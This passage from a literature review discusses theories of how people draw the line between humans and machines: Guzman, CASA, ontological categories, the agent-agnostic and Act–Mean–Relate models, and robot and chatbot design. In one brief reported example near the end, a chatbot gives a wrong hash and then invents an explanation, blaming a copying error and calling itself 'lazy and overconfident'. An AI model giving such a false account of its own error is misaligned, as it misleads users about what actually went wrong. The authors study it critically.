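Guingrich and Graziano do not report testing whether anthropomorphism rose or fell over the three weeks. They could not have measured it before the first conversation, because participants had not yet encountered what they would be rating. Even comparing days 7 and 21 might have missed most of the change, because the tool-or-friend ratings in Kirk and colleagues' experiment seem to have settled within a week.

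## Theories of communication across the boundary

In the theory of communication that Guzman built on her interviews, a person's idea of how humans and computers differ contributes to their general view of the machine as a communicator. That view then affects whether they talk to the machine at all, when they prefer it to a human, and what they expect from it. Guzman calls ideas about these differences "one of many elements" that shape the exchange. Guingrich and Graziano's study of Replika fits this theory, since participants anthropomorphised the chatbot more if they already believed that AI has agency.

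Guzman also argues that the boundaries are social as well as technological, and points to the interviewees who defined humans by their flaws. A computer's efficiency makes people look deficient only if they already judge one another by efficiency. If she is right, two societies with the same devices could draw the boundaries differently. Researchers could not learn what people believe by examining the devices, which is a good reason to ask them, as she advises.

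The claim is modest, so it is easy to accept but hard to test. Guzman doesn't estimate how much these beliefs matter compared with habit or convenience, or say when those would outweigh them. One test would be to ask people what they think computers are and then offer them a choice between a human and a machine adviser. If their answers didn't help predict their choice after controlling for their experience with the technology, that would cast serious doubt on her account.

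### Three dimensions and three uncertainties

Guzman and Lewis had already divided research on communicative AI into three dimensions. The functional dimension covers how people make sense of a machine as a communicator, for instance whether a reader expects news-writing software to supply background as a reporter would. The relational dimension covers how people relate to a machine and, in turn, to themselves and others. In *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026) quote an emergency nurse who had spelled out his needs to a pocket assistant so often that "now I do it with people too".

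The metaphysical dimension covers what blurred boundaries imply for the meaning of "human", "machine" and "communication". For example, Rosa felt that a joking Siri was closing the gap between technology and emotion. The 2020 interviews mostly concern this dimension, but they often bear on the functional one too, as when Dolores explained what a computer is by also saying what it could do for her.

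Joy and colleagues turned each dimension into a kind of uncertainty that people face when they first use an assistant. In 2024 they interviewed nine men who were early adopters of products such as the Rabbit R1, a handheld device, and the Humane AI Pin, a screenless wearable. The makers had advertised an assistant that would learn its owner's routines and carry out tasks across apps.

Functional uncertainty concerns what the assistant can reliably do. When one owner asked his Rabbit to play anything except the Beatles, it played the Beatles. Relational uncertainty concerns how to address the assistant and what kind of exchange it will sustain. One Pin owner found no reliable way to give it commands, while another man liked using the Rabbit in the car because he only had to push a button and talk.

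Metaphysical uncertainty concerns what kind of thing the assistant is, such as a tool or a companion, and what it is reasonable to tell it or expect it to remember. One man dictated his reflections to the Rabbit on his daily walks. He could look up the transcripts afterwards, but nothing he said on one walk affected the device's replies on the next.

The most satisfied owners had given up on the advertised "second self" and used each product for one narrow job. One owner, a nurse, recorded his meetings with patients on the Rabbit and had ChatGPT turn the recordings into draft notes. Joy and colleagues think owners like him were not troubled by what kind of thing the assistant was because they had already decided it was not a companion.

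On that reading, people used the machine according to what they had decided it was, as Guzman would expect. But the nurse had also found the Rabbit's main features useless, so he may have come to see it as a tool because recording was the feature that worked.

The case for a separate metaphysical uncertainty is also weak. Many complaints under that heading are about memory, which is a function. A better device could remember everything and leave its owner just as unsure what it was. The three uncertainties are categories for sorting nine men's accounts. Researchers cannot yet use them as scales to compare groups or track how one person's doubts change.

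### Social responses without belief

CASA poses the most direct challenge to Guzman's theory, because people who respond socially to computers without thinking may do so regardless of what they believe about them. Reeves and Nass held that people are built to err on the side of caution: "When in doubt, treat it as human" (quoted in Etzrodt and Engesser). This is the cautious choice presumably because slighting a person is worse than being polite to a thing.

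Guzman can answer that her clearest cases are about choices and expectations. Dolores had decided to avoid Siri, so its voice had little chance to prompt a social response from her. Curtis compared two possible advisers and explained why he preferred one. An automatic reaction to a machine's social cues can explain how people behave once they are talking to it, but not why someone decides never to talk to it.

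Under this answer, CASA can still explain much of how people treat computers. Curtis might well thank a computer even though he wouldn't take its advice on teaching. The research that van der Goot and Etzrodt recommend could show where one influence gives way to the other. If people who call a chatbot a tool are just as polite to it as people who call it something in between, CASA would be right about politeness, but Guzman could still be right about whom people go to for advice.

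### A category of their own

Guzman's interview question offered participants two categories, human and computer. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* proposed that personified robots, and other personified computer systems with a body, may belong to a new category of being that is neither. Siri has no body, so the original hypothesis doesn't strictly cover it, though the same reasoning might apply.

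Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, reviews studies in which only very young children showed any confusion about whether robots are alive. Older children and adults agreed that they are not. Yet people of all ages were comfortable treating robots as agents that plan, remember and reason. Something that isn't alive but acts on goals doesn't fit well into either the "animal" or the "artefact" category.

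In 2017, Kahn and Shen predicted that today's adults may keep treating robots as exceptions to a two-way division, but that children who grow up with sophisticated social robots will form a third category of equal standing. To test this, researchers would need to compare generations or follow children as they grow up, rather than interview adults once, as Guzman did.

Weisman doubts that robots are so exceptional. Germs, plants and spirits are also hard to classify as animate or inanimate, and people lived with all of them long before there were robots. Young children have notorious difficulty classifying plants. If the boundary was never sharp, the ambiguity of robots does not show that people's basic categories are changing in an unprecedented way. Weisman concedes that robots may still differ, since people seem to regard them as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, but may regard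 a ghost or a germ as neither.

The objection weakens the claim that robots are unique, but people could still form a new category for them, as they could have for spirits. The ratings that placed voice assistants midway between thing and person don't settle whether people do this, since a middle rating may mean "a third kind of thing" or "I can't tell".

Weisman suggests asking what forces act on a robot, as well as what kind of thing it is. Gravity affects a robot as it does a book. Adults also explain a robot's behaviour by its goals and memory, but not by hunger or illness. In an actual encounter, predicting what the robot will do next is likely to be more urgent than deciding whether it is animate.

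Many answers in Guzman's study are of this second kind. When Dolores says that a computer has to be told everything, she is making a claim about what makes it act. People can revise such claims one at a time, without needing a third category for the machine. For example, they can accept that it is intelligent but deny that it has emotions.

Weisman also describes how a change in one sort of belief can lead to a change in the other. A child who learns that food fuels processes inside cells may notice that this is true of both plants and animals, and form the category "living thing". That category then leads the child to look for other shared processes, such as reproduction. Similarly, someone who came to think that software learns rather than merely follows instructions might stop classing it as a tool and start to wonder what else it can do. Research on how some divides support others could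 test this mechanism.

### Roles without regard to who is human

Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, agree that the categories of human and machine are becoming fuzzy. They want researchers to ask what each party does in an exchange, whatever it is made of, rather than add more categories.

Banks and de Graaf start from the transmission model, a standard scheme from the 1940s in which a source encodes a message and sends it over a channel to a receiver, who decodes it. Communication scholars have usually treated machines as the channel, but Banks and de Graaf think humans and machines can each fill any of these positions. For example, a person who memorises a licence plate to tell the police acts as a channel.

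Their main example is an internet-connected toothbrush. On the usual analysis, the user is the source, the brush is the channel, and an app receives data about each stroke and returns feedback. But the brush can also be a source, sending data to its own software. The software becomes a sender when it triggers a reminder beep, which reaches the human receiver through the brush. A researcher who assumed that only the human could send messages would treat the beep as a product feature and miss that it is a message.

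Banks and de Graaf propose three criteria for deciding whether something can fill a role:

- Agency is the capacity to make a difference through action. A speed bump has it, because it makes drivers slow down.
- Interactivity is the potential for a series of exchanges in which each depends on the one before.
- Influence is the potential to have an effect on the other party.

The criteria are broad. Banks and de Graaf deliberately set no degrees or thresholds, so the criteria show what a speed bump and a chatbot have in common more readily than how they differ.

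The agent-agnostic model also leaves out the difference between human and computer that mattered to Curtis. If an experienced teacher and a computer program gave him the same advice on a lesson, the model would classify both as sources, but Curtis would weigh their advice differently because of what he thinks they are. Guzman's theory explains why, while the model describes how the advice reached him. The theory and the model are compatible as long as researchers who ignore the difference when assigning roles don't assume that the receiver ignores it too.

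Dogruel and Dickel (2022), in *Die Kommunikativierung der Maschinen*, come closer to Guzman. They argue that the difference between humans and machines matters less to communication research than the conditions that make people more likely to credit a machine with communicative competence. A person's beliefs about computers could be one of those conditions.

### Act, mean, relate

Edwards and Etzrodt go further by shifting attention from categories to relations. Their Act–Mean–Relate paradigm explains communication with machines through the machines' capacity to act, signify and relate, and gives less weight to each party's internal states. They treat agency and meaning as emerging in a particular situation rather than as fixed properties that one party has and the other lacks.

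This has a clear advantage for a field that studies conversations. People talk with machines every day without having settled whether the machines understand them, and researchers who had to settle that question first could never begin. It also fits the case of the man who dictated his thoughts to the Rabbit. He wanted a companion that would remember earlier walks on later ones. The device failed in that role because of what happened between them, and knowing how he had categorized it would not have been enough to predict that.

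But people do use categories, and a theory that set them aside completely could not explain why Dolores stayed away from Siri, because there was no conversation from which a relation could emerge. The early adopters Joy and colleagues studied also had a category in mind before they touched their devices. Promotional videos and talks had led them to expect a new kind of thing that would act on their behalf, and they were disappointed partly because the devices did not fit that category.

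The paradigm can accommodate this, because Edwards and Etzrodt include in their field the work people do to make machines intelligible, and that work must include deciding what kind of thing a machine is. The promotional videos were also communication, so a relational theorist can say that the owners' categories came from earlier exchanges. That seems right, and it agrees with Guzman's view that the boundaries are social. Researchers can therefore deny that the categories are fixed and still record which ones people bring with them. If they leave the categories out of their data as well as their assumptions, they will lose people's own explanations for their choices.

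### Whether machines should seem human

Designers have to take a position on the boundary regardless of what theorists conclude. Much research on social robots aims to narrow the gap between humans and machines, on the grounds that people find it natural to deal with something that looks and behaves like a person. The promotional video for Pepper, a humanoid robot, presented it as "high tech you can high five".

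In *Moving beyond the mirror*, Gemeinboeck and Saunders (2021) want to keep a machine's difference from humans visible. They cite Guzman's finding that how people view this difference shapes how they interpret and treat a machine. They argue that people bring expectations to a humanlike robot that limit what an encounter with it can come to mean. They also think machinelike robots could pose fewer ethical risks to vulnerable users.

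Their own robot is a plain white cube with no face or limbs. To teach it to move, they recorded dancers moving in a costume of the same shape. The cube can lift a corner, tilt towards a visitor, or tip onto one corner and sway there as if thinking.

The cube shows that a machine can engage people without looking like them. But it may not keep people aware of the boundary between human and machine, because its movements come from human dancers and can lead people to see intentions in a box. Gemeinboeck and Saunders describe the effect as an ambiguous zone between subject and object. In Kim and McGill's experiment, dancing also made a humanoid robot seem to have more of a mind. A machinelike shape may therefore do little to stop people attributing a mind to a robot if its movement suggests one.

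Gemeinboeck and Saunders accept that their approach will not suit every robot and is harder to apply to narrowly defined tasks. Guzman's interviews do not clearly support their approach. Dolores, for example, would be unlikely to talk to Siri even if it were more obviously mechanical.

A chatbot has no body that could be made less human, so its language would have to show that it isn't human. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) explain why that is difficult in *Speaking to No One*. They use the term "ontological dissonance" for the conflict between a chatbot seeming to be someone and no one being there. They assume without argument that current systems are not conscious.

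In one of Brosnahan and Lipińska's examples, which involves no affection, a user asked a chatbot to compute a hash, a string of characters derived from a number, and got a wrong answer. When the user asked why, the chatbot blamed a copying error and then said it had been "lazy and overconfident". They regard this as a false account that describes the error as though a person had made it.

Some researchers would ban chatbots from using phrases such as "I care". Brosnahan and Lipińska reply that "I think" and "in my opinion" also imply a speaker, so the ban would leave most of the problem unsolved. They also expect little from disclaimers, because a chatbot can deny that it understands while still responding attentively, and an emotionally invested user may conclude that it is hiding something or is not allowed to say more.

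Brosnahan and Lipińska compare this to a double bind, in which a person faces two conflicting demands and cannot comfortably leave. The classic case is a child whose parent asks for a hug while drawing away. For a user who has become attached to a chatbot, ending the conversation feels like losing someone, but continuing means ignoring what the chatbot is. They think this conflict can contribute to delusions in a small number of vulnerable people. They say most users resolve it without distress by treating the system as a tool.

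Their argument is philosophical, and they report no test of it. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, but note that the figure doesn't show whether the distress began before the chatbot use. Kirk and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support, since a warmer manner changed how conscious AI seemed more than it changed what people believed. A disclaimer that addresses people's beliefs may therefore not change how conscious the AI seems to them.

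If Brosnahan and Lipińska are right, keeping a chatbot's difference from humans visible would require changing its grammar as well as its tone. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that differ only in whether they use the first person, then measure what users think the chatbot is and how attached they become. They would also need to record what users lose, such as the enjoyment Rosa got from Siri.
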